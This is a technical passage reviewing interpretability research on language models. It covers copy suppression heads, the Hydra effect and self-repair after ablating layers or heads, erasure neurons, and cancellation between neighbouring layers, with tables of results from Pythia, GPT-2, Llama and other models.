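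However, better calibration could be a side effect. McDougall and colleagues suggest two other reasons why such heads might form. Most words are more likely to occur again once they have occurred in a text, so early layers may learn to copy them indiscriminately, and negative heads may then form to correct this. Or, in models that use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, the heads may correct a resulting tendency to treat the current word as a candidate for the next one. The second reason cannot be the whole explanation, because the researchers also found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models, which use separate matrices. Copy suppression also doesn't require dropout, since the Pythia models were trained without it.

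The researchers proposed testing the copying theory by checking whether negative heads form when other heads start to copy. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found that name movers in Pythia models emerge after about 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, and copy suppression heads emerge on the same timescale.

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied that period more closely in three Pythia models. After 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the right name in only 32 percent of cases, although its predictions on general text were improving. A set of heads was copying the repeated name, "John" in the usual example, and replacing those heads' outputs with averages raised the name margin by 0.80 logits. L8H9, the head that does most to suppress the repeated name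 in the finished model, put less than 1 percent of its attention on the second "John" at this stage, but 85 percent a thousand steps later.

Dahiya and Blondin then copied L8H9's final weights into the early model. The margin rose from −0.75 to +0.85, which closed 35 percent of the gap to the finished model's margin. Equivalent copying in the two larger models closed 68 and 41 percent of the gap.

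Copying appeared before suppression, as one would expect if suppressive heads form to correct naive copying. But Dahiya and Blondin point out that the training data could also produce this order, and they did not alter training to test this. They also selected L8H9 for its effect on the name margin. That effect does not establish that the head's attention depends on what earlier layers predict, which is the distinctive feature of L10H7.

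### Other models

Suppressive heads are common, but they do not always suppress the right answer. Tigges and colleagues found that copy suppression heads in Pythia help with the name task by lowering the wrong name. In their explanation, earlier layers predict both names strongly and the heads lower the one that occurs more often. Such a head cannot repair the margin by suppressing "Mary" less. Pythia-410M also has heads that lower the correct name, and two of them were responsible for much of the compensation in the freezing experiment by Gupta and colleagues.

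Tigges and colleagues counted a head as copy suppressing if the mechanism explained more than 10 percent of its effect. This threshold is low, given that many ordinary GPT-2 heads did well on parts of the same test.

In GPT-2 medium, McDougall and colleagues repeated the query-key test on every head. The two heads that stood out most were among the three that lowered the name margin most. L19H1, the negative head that Merullo and colleagues studied in that model, raises the margin by lowering the wrong name, so it is presumably a different head. The Stanford version of GPT-2 small is harder to classify. Its compensating head attends equally to both names before any ablation, whereas the negative heads in OpenAI's version do so only after they lose their input from the name movers. The two versions may therefore produce similar results through different mechanisms.

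There is better evidence that individual heads suppress copying in more than one task. When a sequence of random tokens repeats, a model can predict each next token by copying the one that followed last time. Some heads, which McDougall and colleagues call anti-induction heads, lower that token's logit. Among heads in several model families that suppress copying on both tasks, stronger suppression with random tokens tends to go with stronger suppression with names. In GPT-2 small, L10H7 has the highest score on both.

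Campregher and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, came to a similar conclusion about prompts that contradict a fact the model has learned. Some heads favour the true answer on these prompts. The researchers attribute this to general copy suppression rather than detection of false statements, because strengthening these heads can also inhibit correct facts. In larger models, the heads behaved in a more specialized way, with effects that depended more on the subject of the question.

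A model can also lower a word's logit by making the heads that promote it less active. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" with versions containing "not". In Google's Gemma 3 12B, heads such as L31H13 normally attend to "Spain" and support "Madrid". When the question contains "not", they attend less to "Spain" and give "Madrid" less support. Yoon and colleagues call this suppression too, but L31H13 is a promoting head that has become less active, whereas L10H7 lowers a logit by becoming more active.

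## The Hydra effect: compensation after a layer or a head is removed

Most of the evidence on backup heads and negative heads comes from one task in one small model, but two studies measured compensation more broadly. McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers from a 7-billion-parameter model while it recalled facts, and Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from several models as the models processed ordinary text.

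### Two measures of importance that disagreed

McGrath and colleagues originally wanted to automate ablation experiments, not to study compensation. A program would repeatedly remove parts of a model and infer the model's structure from the damage. This works only if the damage from removing a part reflects how much that part contributes.

The model had about 7 billion parameters and the same design as Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model. It had 32 layers, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Its developers trained it without dropout, which Wang and colleagues had suspected of causing backup heads. The 1,209 prompts came from Counterfact, a collection of factual statements. Each prompt gives a subject and a relation, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and the model has to complete the statement, in this case with "baseball".

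For each prompt, the researchers took the token that the intact model ranked highest and measured how important each layer was to that token's logit. They measured both the layer's direct effect in the normal run and its total effect under resample ablation.

The two measures agreed reasonably well only in the late layers, which have few layers after them to respond. In the other layers, the measures were poorly correlated, and the damage was usually smaller than the direct effect.

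### Before and after the removal of a layer

To find out why, McGrath and colleagues measured how the other layers changed after an ablation. They ran a prompt normally and recorded each layer's direct effect on the top token. Then they replaced the output of one attention layer at the last token position, let the later layers recompute, and recorded the direct effects again. Any change in a later layer's direct effect is a response to the ablation.

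In one example, McGrath et al. ablated attention layer 18, and attention layer 20 then raised the top token's logit much more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical serpent that grew new heads to replace severed ones. They admit the comparison is loose, since sometimes only one head grows in importance and the ablation still does some damage on average.

The other attention layers after layer 18 barely changed. Many of the late MLP layers lowered the top token's logit in the intact model, and they lowered it less after the ablation. Their contributions kept almost the same pattern from layer to layer but were smaller. The erasing network in the first section behaves the same way.

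The ablation affected only the last position of the prompt, so layer 20 could still collect everything the model had computed about Honus Wagner from the earlier positions. This gave layer 20 the bypass that the other toy network needs. Ablating only the last position also limits the result, because the experiment could not detect compensation for work that a layer does at earlier positions.

Layer 20 restored some of the lost logit, but it is less clear whether it replaced anything else. Later layers also take layer 18's output as input. Layer 20 might have supplied them with the missing information, or they might not have needed it. McGrath and colleagues note that one would have to ablate several layers together to find out.

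### How much the later layers restored

McGrath and colleagues describe these examples as largely anecdotal. They therefore repeated the measurement for every layer and every prompt, and added up the responses to each ablation. They call the sum the compensatory effect. For an ablation of attention layer m, it is

compensatory effect = sum of ΔDE over attention layers after m + sum of ΔDE over MLP layers from m onward

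where ΔDE is again the change in a layer's direct effect. The second sum includes MLP layer m because it comes after attention layer m. The following numbers are made up to show how the calculation works:

| | Direct effect before | Direct effect after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention layer 18 (ablated) | +2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Attention layer 20 | +0.5 | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| Later MLP layers | −1.5 | −0.9 | +0.6 |
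| Sum | +1.0 | +0.4 | −0.6 |

The compensatory effect is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 logits, or 70 percent of the 2.0 logits that layer 18 had contributed. It is almost the same as self-repair in the formula from the first section, but has no separate term for changes in the final normalization.

Compensation depended on the position of the ablated layer. Early layers had little direct effect for later layers to restore, and the last layers had few layers after them to compensate. In the layers between, the compensatory effect correlated closely with the direct effect across prompts, most strongly at layer 23, where compensation explained 92 percent of the variance.

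That figure is easy to mistake for the share of the loss that the network restored. It comes from fitting a straight line through the prompts:

compensatory effect ≈ slope × direct effect + constant

The variance explained measures how close the prompts lie to the line. The slope measures how much compensation increases for each additional logit of direct effect. The slope was below 1 for every layer after layer 13, so ablating these layers still reduced the logit, but by much less than their direct effects. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, it made up for about 70 percent of the lost direct effect.

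The type of compensation also changed with the depth of the ablated layer. When the researchers ablated earlier layers, later attention layers supplied much of the response. By layer 22, the MLP response was considerably more predictive than the attention response, and at layer 23 almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers that lowered the top token less than they did without the ablation.

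This makes layer 23 a poor example of the Hydra effect, even though McGrath and colleagues attribute the 92 percent to it. In their terms, the compensation there came mostly from a loss of erasure, not from one layer taking over from another. The 70 percent figure combines both kinds of compensation, so it does not measure how much of a layer's function another layer can take over.

### Single heads on ordinary text

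The Chinchilla experiment left open whether compensation is common outside factual prompts and what happens at a finer scale than whole layers. Rushing and Nanda investigated both questions by resample-ablating each attention head in Pythia-1B separately, using 1 million tokens from The Pile, the text collection on which the Pythia models were trained. They measured the logit of the token that came next in the text, whether or not the model had ranked it first.

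For each head, they averaged the direct effect and the change in the logit over all the tokens. They then plotted the heads as points, with the direct effect on the horizontal axis and the change in the logit on the vertical axis. Without compensation, removing a head with a direct effect of 0.1 changes the logit by −0.1, so the head lies on the diagonal line y = −x. With complete compensation, the logit does not change and the head lies on the horizontal axis. Partly repaired heads lie between the two lines:

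−1 < change in logit / direct effect < 0

Many of the heads in Pythia-1B were in this region, including heads in the last layer. Pythia models run the attention heads and the MLP layer of each layer in parallel, so only the final normalization can compensate for ablating a last-layer head. Equivalent plots for Pythia-410M, GPT-2 medium and Meta's Llama-7B also showed repair. The repair was incomplete on average, since ablating these heads still changed the logit slightly but noticeably.

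However, these averages obscure much of the detail, because a head's direct effect is close to zero on most tokens. When Rushing and Nanda looked only at the 2 percent of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, they found repair in many heads in the later layers of every model. The amount of repair varied widely, even between heads in the same layer.

Rushing and Nanda point out that when one head strongly favours the right token, other components probably favour it too. The selected tokens are therefore probably easy for the model to predict. Repair may be weaker, or different, on tokens where a head's support is weak or where it favours a wrong continuation.

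### Variation from token to token

The 70 percent figure from the Chinchilla experiment is not a general rule. Rushing and Nanda explicitly reject the idea that later components repair all late heads by a fixed percentage. Their plots of results for 5,000 individual tokens for each of four hand-picked heads in Pythia-410M show why.

Two of these heads, L22H11 and L20H6, showed partial repair on average. On individual tokens, the repair ranged from almost nothing to more than the head's whole direct effect.

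The other two heads, L23H1 and L20H14, showed no clear relationship between the direct effect and the change in the logit. This would be expected of a head that contributes little, but L20H14 had large direct effects on some tokens. Rushing and Nanda suggest that later components may compensate almost completely for its removal, in which case the change in the logit would not depend on how much the head had been contributing.

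Some of the scatter could come from the replacement outputs, because Rushing and Nanda plotted each head's original direct effect and ignored the replacement's. But this is unlikely to explain why the relationship was visible for only some heads.

Rushing and Nanda had expected removing single heads to give cleaner results than removing whole layers, since it is a much smaller change, but the results were just as noisy. In *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale*, Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych (2026) did get clearer results from single heads. They compared toy transformers trained on artificial sequences with a nested structure to ones trained on sequences without it. When they ablated single heads, compensation was clearly stronger in the models trained on nested sequences. When they ablated whole layers, the difference was too weak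 to remain significant after a correction for multiple tests. They suggest this is because a layer contains several heads whose effects on later layers partly cancel.

### Heads without obvious repair

Rushing and Nanda write that other components do not seem to make up for the loss of induction heads or the previous-token heads that supply them, but they call this anecdotal and give no figures. They suggest that the tasks these heads perform are so basic that the model always relies on the same heads for them. They also describe the S-inhibition heads from the name task as part of a complex circuit that a model could not easily repeat in several layers.

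Their method is not well suited to testing this, because previous-token heads and S-inhibition heads work mainly through other heads, so they have little direct effect for other components to restore. Induction heads are easier to test because they can promote the next token directly.

Two studies from 2026 cast doubt on the claim about induction heads. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, ablated five induction heads in several models and describes GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large as extreme cases of compensation. Wang also ablated a group of closely connected heads that included all five induction heads and two of the three name movers from the name task, which removed 94.7 percent of the model's ability to copy from earlier text.

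However, a small loss after the removal of five heads does not have to involve self-repair. Larger models have more heads, and others may already have been doing the same copying. If their contributions stay the same after the ablation, the model has surplus induction heads, but nothing has compensated for the removed ones.

Gong and colleagues looked for an actual change in the remaining heads by applying their search method to induction, duplicate-token, S-inhibition and name-mover heads. In 11 of 12 test cases, the growth in the remaining heads' importance was positively correlated with a separate measure of how much each head contributed to repair. This suggests that repair extends to the types of head that seemed to lack it, although a correlation does not measure how much of the loss these heads restored.

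### Larger models

Neither of the two original studies compared models of different sizes after equal amounts of damage. Gupta and colleagues did this for the name task in six Pythia models. In each model, they zeroed the heads that copy the right name, beginning with the strongest, until they had removed a direct contribution of roughly 0.8 logits to the name margin. Where zeroing whole heads would have overshot, they weakened the last head instead. They then measured the effect on 2,000 new prompts. All the figures in the table except the percentages are in logits:

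| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Change in name margin | Share restored | From negative heads | From other heads | From MLP layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.797 | +0.067 | 108% | +0.583 | +0.171 | −0.010 |
| 1B | 0.795 | +0.226 | 128% | −0.045 | +1.106 | −0.085 |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | +0.027 | 104% | +0.003 | +0.754 | −0.002 |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | −0.476 | 46% | +0.167 | +0.093 | +0.087 |
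| 6.9B | 0.829 | −0.561 | 32% | +0.106 | +0.068 | +0.085 |
| 12B | 0.851 | −0.581 | 32% | +0.076 | +0.071 | +0.073 |

The share restored also includes the effect of the final normalization, which is not in the last three columns. The three smallest models restored more than was lost, while the two largest restored only about a third of the loss.

The source of the repair also varied between models. In the 410M model, it came mostly from negative heads, which lower the margin by about 1.1 logits when the model is intact. In the intact 12B model, they lower it by only 0.2 logits, so there is much less suppression to release. In the 1B and 1.4B models, almost all of the repair came from other attention heads. One head was enough to cover 90 percent of the positive attention response in the 1B model, much like the single attention layer that took over in the Chinchilla example, but it took 34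 heads to reach that share in the 12B model.

The small net response in the 12B model hides a larger one. When Gupta and colleagues froze those 34 heads at their normal outputs, the name margin fell by another 0.30 logits, although the net change across all the remaining ordinary heads had been only 0.07. This may be because some heads compensated while others made the damage worse, but Gupta and colleagues did not test this.

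Compensation also declines with model size when heads are damaged rather than removed. Gupta and colleagues damaged heads by rounding their weights to 4-bit numbers, a common way to make models cheaper to run. The share of the lost contribution that reached the output rose from 55 percent in Pythia-410M to 91 percent in Pythia-12B, with some variation in between. In Meta's OPT models, it rose from 41 percent at 125 million parameters to 98 percent at 6.7 billion.

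However, size alone cannot explain how much a model compensates. The Chinchilla-type model restored about 70 percent of the loss in its middle layers, more than twice the share in Pythia-6.9B, which is almost the same size. Several differences between the experiments could contribute to this gap. McGrath and colleagues replaced one attention layer at one position, in prompts about facts. Gupta and colleagues zeroed similar heads at every position, which may have removed some of the heads best able to compensate for the others. The comparison across Pythia models is more reliable because it keeps the task and the type of damage the same, but it covers only one task.

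### Newer models and ordinary runs

Researchers have also found repair in models newer than Pythia, which dates from 2023. Gupta and colleagues found it on the name task in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, released in 2024. Ahmad and colleagues found compensation in four other 2024 models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, when the models judged statements true or false. They identified one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of the total effect on the verdict. When they reversed the signal in these neurons, some later neurons that had opposed the right verdict began to support it.

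The erasure that McGrath and colleagues saw in late MLP layers may be part of a more general pattern. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in runs without ablation. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. Over about 100,000 tokens, the average similarity was around −0.2, and as low as −0.4 for some pairs, so each layer was partly undoing what the previous layer had written.

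An average similarity of −0.2 is large for the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, because random vectors in so many dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. For random vectors, a similarity below −0.1 would be a six-standard-deviation event. Patrawala and colleagues found the pattern in five of the seven model families they studied, mostly in the first two-thirds of the layers. Both attention and MLP layers contributed to it.

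Patrawala and colleagues also changed the strength of a layer's output and found that the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. Ablating a layer should therefore also remove the correction that would have followed it, as happened with the MLP layers in the Chinchilla-type model. But they compared whole vectors, and most of a layer's output is unrelated to the logit of any particular token, so their figures cannot be converted into a percentage of repair. The correction also can't be necessary for self-repair, because they did not find it in GPT-2, where other researchers have found backup heads and copy suppression.

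Rohweder and colleagues tracked layer-level compensation through the training of OLMo-1B, which has publicly available checkpoints. They ablated each layer and measured how much the next layer's influence on the correct token changed. Early in training, compensation appeared in the deeper layers. By the end, it was concentrated in the middle layers, where McGrath and colleagues also found the strongest response.

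### Features and longer outputs

Both original studies measured repair in the logit of a single token. A component can also provide information that later components use, such as the fact that a text is about sport. Interpretability researchers call such information a feature. McGrath and colleagues asked whether there is a Hydra effect for features but did not test this. Rushing and Nanda name the focus on direct effects as a major limitation of their work.

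Ahmad and colleagues argue that direct effects on the logits become less reliable further from the output, and that earlier studies found compensating components only in late layers for this reason. A middle layer may write information in a form that only later layers turn into a prediction. Its direct effect would then not include most of what it does, including any compensation.

*Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026) comes closer to testing whether models compensate for removed features. The experimenters removed directions in the residual stream that represent a concept, at one or more depths, and measured how clearly the concept could still be distinguished at the final layer. In 40 of 42 cases across three models, removing the concept at the deepest location was more effective than removing it at any other single location. Removing it earlier leaves the model more layers in which to rebuild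 it.

The experimenters treat this as a complication, because it makes deep locations look important whatever their actual role. The rebuilding is the interesting part for self-repair, but the experiment does not isolate it. In Pythia-6.9B and GPT-2 XL, removing the concept at all locations together was less effective than the best single removal. The removals may have worked against each other. The result could also be an artefact, because an early removal changes the later representation, and the direction stored for a later layer may no longer match it.

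These studies also don't test longer outputs. Rushing and Nanda tested a million tokens, but the model predicted each one from existing text, so a wrong prediction never became part of the input for the next. When a model writes its own text, an ablation that later layers only partly compensate for might change one word and then everything that follows, or it might make no difference if the right word remains the most likely. McGrath and colleagues asked whether sequence length affects compensation. Ahmad and colleagues, who also measured a single answer token, leave text generation as an open question.

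*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) fills part of this gap. It uses school mathematics problems to measure how skipping a layer affects later layers at subsequent token positions. The models include Llama 3.1, with up to 405 billion parameters, and the 2025 Qwen 3 family. However, the measurement does not show whether a change in a later layer repairs the damage or spreads it.

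## Erasure and anti-erasure in later MLP layers

When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layers in the Chinchilla-type model, the late MLP layers lowered the top token's logit less than before. Rushing and Nanda use a small example to show why this counts as self-repair. An early component adds x to a token's logit. A later component, which takes the early one's output as part of its input, subtracts 0.7x from the same logit, so together they contribute 0.3x. If researchers zero the early component, the later one may have nothing left to cancel, and its contribution also falls to zero. The logit then drops by only 0.3x instead of the early component's direct effect of x, so self-repair is −0.3x − (−x) = 0.7x.

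In the intact model, later MLP layers cancel some of an earlier component's effect, which is called erasure. The loss of this cancellation after the earlier component is ablated is called anti-erasure. No other component takes over the ablated component's function. Negative heads produce the same kind of repair when they suppress a predicted word less.

The example depends on a causal link between the two components. Suppose that a third component, earlier than both, causes one to add x and the other to subtract 0.7x. In ordinary text their contributions would rise and fall together, just as in erasure. But ablating the component that adds x would leave the other at −0.7x:

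| | Intact model | Early component ablated, causal link | Early component ablated, common cause only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early component | +x | 0 | 0 |
| Later component | −0.7x | 0 | −0.7x |
| Sum | +0.3x | 0 | −0.7x |
| Change in logit | | −0.3x | −x |
| Self-repair | | 0.7x | 0 |

Rushing and Nanda don't count it as erasure when a common cause leads two components to make opposite contributions. Researchers therefore have to change the earlier component and see whether the later one responds, because opposite contributions in normal runs are not enough to establish erasure.

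### A few neurons with large effects

McGrath and colleagues measured whole MLP layers, which contain thousands of neurons. A layer's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs. Each neuron adds a fixed vector d to the residual stream, multiplied by an activation a that depends on the input. Its direct effect on a token's logit is

direct effect of a neuron = a × (d · w) / S

where w is the token's unembedding vector and S is the normalization scale. With S held at its original value, an earlier ablation can change this effect only by changing a. If d · w is negative, the neuron lowers the logit when it is active, and it repairs the logit by becoming less active. With made-up numbers, if (d · w) / S is −0.5 and the activation falls from 0.8 to 0.2, the direct effect goes from −0.4 to −0.1, which is 0.3 logits of self-repair.

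Rushing and Nanda looked for erasure neurons in Pythia-160M. They resample-ablated L10H11, an attention head just before the final MLP layer, on text from The Pile. They kept the 2 percent of cases in which that MLP layer repaired the most, and in each case picked the neuron that contributed most to the repair. This neuron usually had a negative direct effect in the intact model and a less negative one after the ablation. Yet the MLP layer as a whole usually raised the correct token's logit, often by a lot, so measuring only the layer's total effect would have missed the erasure.

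Choosing the neuron that rose most makes this pattern look somewhat clearer than it is. A neuron that starts far below zero has more room to rise, so this choice favours neurons that were lowering the logit. But a neuron that was already raising the logit could also have risen most.

Rushing and Nanda measured how concentrated the repair is by ablating one late head in each of four models, chosen for its large average direct effect, and dividing each final-layer neuron's repair by the head's direct effect. In Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired most made up for 10 percent of the direct effect of L30H8 in over 40 percent of cases. Ten percent is about 1,100 times what each of the layer's 11,008 neurons would supply if they shared the whole effect equally. A small number of neurons also did much of the repair in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, which have between 3,072 and 4,096 neurons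 per layer.

However, these neurons are only part of the layer's response. Rushing and Nanda estimate that about 60 percent of final-layer neurons barely change, while the other 40 percent shift slightly, some raising the logit and some lowering it. These shifts mostly cancel out, but their absolute values add up to a substantial total. In Pythia-410M, the 1,000 neurons that repaired most accounted for only about half of that total.

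The small shifts make it hard to say what share of the repair comes from a few neurons. If ten neurons restore 0.5 logits and hundreds of others remove 0.3, the layer's net repair is 0.2 logits, so the ten neurons account for 250 percent of it. Rushing and Nanda decided against a summary figure because small changes in the set-up could alter it. They say only that the top few neurons often add up to most of the layer's repair.

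In GPT-2 small and the two Pythia models, the neurons that repaired most generally lowered the logit in the intact model. In Llama-7B, only the top repairing neuron did so on average. The next-highest neurons therefore look less like erasure neurons and more like the backup heads, which raise the logit further after an ablation. Llama-7B is the largest of the four models, but testing one head per model is not enough to tell whether size is the reason.

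The neurons also differ between prompts. For L10H11, Rushing and Nanda took the 2 percent of tokens with the most repair and listed the ten final-layer neurons that repaired most on each. No neuron was in the top ten for more than 16 percent of these tokens, though a neuron picked at random from the 3,072 would be there only about 0.3 percent of the time. So some neurons recur, but a head has no fixed set of erasure neurons comparable to the eight heads that seem to back up the name movers.

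### Which tokens the neurons suppress

One possible reason for the variation is that each neuron suppresses only certain tokens. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes suppression neurons in the late layers of GPT-2 models, each of which lowers the logits of a related set of tokens, such as years. These neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to that set. The paper attributes this to the neurons activating when such a token is plausible but not certain.

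Rushing and Nanda suggest that their erasure neurons may be related. A neuron that suppresses years would then repair predictions of years but not of names. It would work much like L10H7, because ablating a head that promotes "1970" would make a year less likely and so reduce the neuron's activation. This fits the evidence, but the neuron might also respond to the surrounding text and stay just as active without the head, as in the common-cause case.

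Suppression neurons are located where they could contribute to erasure. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) reports that they are densest in the final layers of every model studied, where they outnumber the neurons that promote tokens. The paper lists several functions they might have, including deleting old features, ruling out invalid tokens and making the final prediction less confident.

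Other neurons erase information about the input. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) examined neurons in Meta's OPT models that respond to particular tokens. More than 80 percent of them produce output that counteracts the token that activates them. This removes traces of the current word, which is rarely also the next word, rather than suppressing a predicted word.

Researchers can find some candidates for erasure from the weights alone, by checking whether a neuron's output vector points against the direction that activates it. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) calls these depletion neurons and finds them mostly in the last few layers. But a neuron's effect also depends on the text. One depletion neuron strengthened the direction for "again" in some contexts, because its activation function gave a slightly negative value where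 one would expect roughly zero. Small negative values like this matter a great deal for cancellation between layers.

### Cancellation between neighbouring layers

The neuron experiments looked for erasure by ablating a head. Patrawala and colleagues instead found cancellation between neighbouring layers in ordinary runs, with a reported cosine similarity near −0.2. They found it in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2. Layers further apart did not cancel each other on average.

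MLP layers did most of the correcting. Each one's output tended to oppose the outputs of the previous MLP layer and the attention layer just before it. The outputs of attention layers partly opposed those of earlier MLP layers but were positively correlated with those of other attention layers.

A negative similarity could come from a common cause, so Patrawala and colleagues also intervened. Let v be what one layer adds and x the residual stream before it. The next layer normally receives x + v. They changed this to

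x + (1 + α)v

for values of α between −1 and 1. Setting α to 1 doubles v. The correction strengthened and weakened almost in a straight line with α. With v removed completely (α = −1), the similarity could become positive, so that the next layer was adding some of the missing vector back. This boost was strongest in the earlier layers. At several times the normal strength of v, the correction began to weaken.

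The researchers then asked whether the next layer shrinks all of v or only parts of it. They computed the layer's Jacobian, a matrix that gives the approximate change in its output for any small change in its input, and found the eigenvectors of a symmetrized version. For a change along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ,

total change after the layer ≈ (1 + λ) × change before the layer

An eigenvalue of −1 means that the layer cancels the change completely, 0 means that it has no effect on the change, and +0.5 means that it increases the change by half. In Llama 3.1 8B, about three quarters of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative. Patrawala and colleagues took 50 cases in which neighbouring layers cancelled, and looked at the 50 eigenvectors that carried most of v in each. Their eigenvalues fell into two groups, one near −1 and one near +0.5. If the layer had shrunk v evenly, there would have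 been a single group, so the researchers concluded that the correction is selective.

This cancellation develops during training. In OLMo 7B, Patrawala and colleagues saw no consistent cancellation 5 percent of the way through training. By 21 percent, or about 0.5 trillion tokens, it had appeared in the middle layers, and it then grew stronger and spread to more layers. Two OLMo 2 models followed the same course. The researchers also considered whether normalization might be responsible, since it removes information about the residual stream's length from a layer's input and could cause the layer to add too much. But Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 place their normalization differently and still show the cancellation.

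### The propose-and-reject hypothesis

Patrawala and colleagues' propose-and-reject hypothesis is that one layer adds several candidate features and the next, with more context available, removes the wrong ones. They give the example of the token "202" at the end of "1,808,202", where one layer might add features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might remove all but "million".

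Some of their results fit this idea. In text written by Llama 3.1 8B, numbers, dates and punctuation had the most corrections, with an average of 16.7 for the token "202" compared with 7.6 for "sustainability". The meaning of a number or a comma depends heavily on the surrounding text. The average number of corrections per token also rose by about one for every thousand tokens of added context. But Patrawala and colleagues say they did not test the hypothesis, and they never identified a candidate feature and followed it from one layer to the next.

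Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, offer a simpler explanation and weaken the main evidence for selectivity. They removed the previous layer's output v from the input of the next MLP layer and measured how much that MLP then wrote along v. This let them divide the next layer's total output along v, in units of v's length, into three parts:

output along v = A + C − D

A is what the attention layer adds along v. C is what the MLP adds along v even when v is missing from its input. D, the damping, is how much less the MLP adds because v is present. Neighbouring layers cancel when D is greater than A + C. These are averages over a range of layers in the first two-thirds of each model:

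| Model | A + C | D | Net output along v |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.253 | 0.497 | −0.244 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.141 | 0.276 | −0.135 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.196 | 0.361 | −0.165 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.100 | 0.148 | −0.048 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.319 | 0.141 | +0.178 |

The damping in Llama models comes mainly from an odd property of their neurons. Each neuron has a gate, and its output is

φ(gate input) × (linear input) × d

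where φ is close to zero for negative gate inputs, which is when the gate counts as closed. But φ is not exactly zero there. It dips slightly below, to −0.278 at the lowest. Suppose a neuron's output vector d points along the direction that its linear input detects. With φ at 1.5 and a linear input of 2, the neuron adds 3d and strengthens that direction. With the gate closed and φ at −0.1, it adds −0.2d and weakens the direction a little.

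One such neuron has little effect, but in the ten gated models that Dam and Gopalakrishnan studied, the neurons in an MLP layer together shrank an average direction by 15 to 46 percent, depending on the model. In these models, 62 to 83 percent of gates were closed at any given token, and most neurons in the middle layers had outputs aligned with their inputs.

If the next layer were picking out mistakes in v, it should damp v more than it damps unrelated vectors of the same kind. Dam and Gopalakrishnan compared v with the output of the same layer at a different token. In all ten gated models, the MLP damped the other token's output slightly more. They also repeated the eigenvalue analysis on Llama 3.1 8B, with the same text and the same way of choosing cases:

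| Vector | Eigenvalues below −0.75 | Eigenvalues above +0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Previous layer's output | 37% | 29% |
| Same layer's output at another token | 41% | 16% |
| Random vector | 18% | 8% |

The group of eigenvalues near −1 is at least as large for the other token's output, so it does not show that the layer is correcting what it has just received. The group of positive eigenvalues is larger for the actual output, so the layer may selectively strengthen what it receives. These comparisons use whole vectors, and a layer could still reject particular features within them. The propose-and-reject hypothesis is therefore not refuted, but the result that most favoured it no longer supports it.

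The strongest evidence that closed gates cause the cancellation comes from changing them. Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued to train Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually reducing the negative values of φ to zero. The average similarity between neighbouring layers rose from −0.184 to +0.021, whereas in a copy trained on the same text with φ unchanged, it ended at −0.170. The same happened in Llama 3.2 1B. The comparison makes it unlikely that further training alone removed the cancellation, although both models are small and the altered versions predicted text less well than their unaltered copies.

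Dam and Gopalakrishnan also correct the reported size of the effect. When they ran Patrawala and colleagues' code on Llama 3.1 8B, the effect averaged about −0.12 to −0.13 over the relevant layers, and only the strongest pairs reached −0.2.

### GPT-2 and Phi

Patrawala and colleagues found no cancellation in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, and suggested that dropout, which both designs include, might be the reason. The decomposition gives different results for the two. In Phi-3-mini, every layer adds a component that is the same for all tokens, which makes neighbouring layers look similar. Removing this component changes the similarity from +0.083 to −0.047, so Phi-3-mini does have weak cancellation.

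The positive result in GPT-2 small is real. Each MLP layer damps the previous layer's output, but it also adds more than twice as much along the same direction for other reasons. Dam and Gopalakrishnan do not know why GPT-2 adds so much, so dropout could still play some part. Neither GPT-2 nor Pythia-160M has gates, and in both models the damping comes from active neurons whose output vectors point against their inputs, but Pythia-160M's layers do cancel the previous layer's output.

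### From cancellation to self-repair

The damping D links the two kinds of experiment because it measures how an MLP responds when researchers remove the previous layer's output from its input. The MLP writes more along the removed vector, and D is the size of this increase as a fraction of the vector's length. D is about 28 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and about 14 percent for GPT-2 small. GPT-2 small therefore has the response that anti-erasure requires, even though its neighbouring layers do not cancel overall.

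Later MLP layers also respond. In the gated models, the damping two layers later was still 90 to 95 percent as strong per unit of the original vector. The cancellation appears confined to neighbouring layers partly because the layer in between has already removed some of the vector and attention layers add more in its direction. Several MLP layers could therefore each compensate slightly for an ablated component.

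These percentages do not apply to every direction, and a token's logit depends on only one direction. In the gated models, MLP layers amplified between 22 and 38 percent of directions instead of shrinking them. If the correct token's direction is one of these, ablating a component that writes along it also removes the amplification, so the logit falls by more than the direct effect. This may be one reason repair varies so much from token to token.

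The experiments also cover different depths. Rushing and Nanda found their erasure neurons in the final MLP layer, while the cancellation is strongest in the first two-thirds of the network. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* compared each layer's output in Llama 3.1 70B with the residual stream, using ten school mathematics problems. After the first few layers, most layers in the first half of the network produced outputs that opposed the stream, while those in the second half mostly reinforced it.

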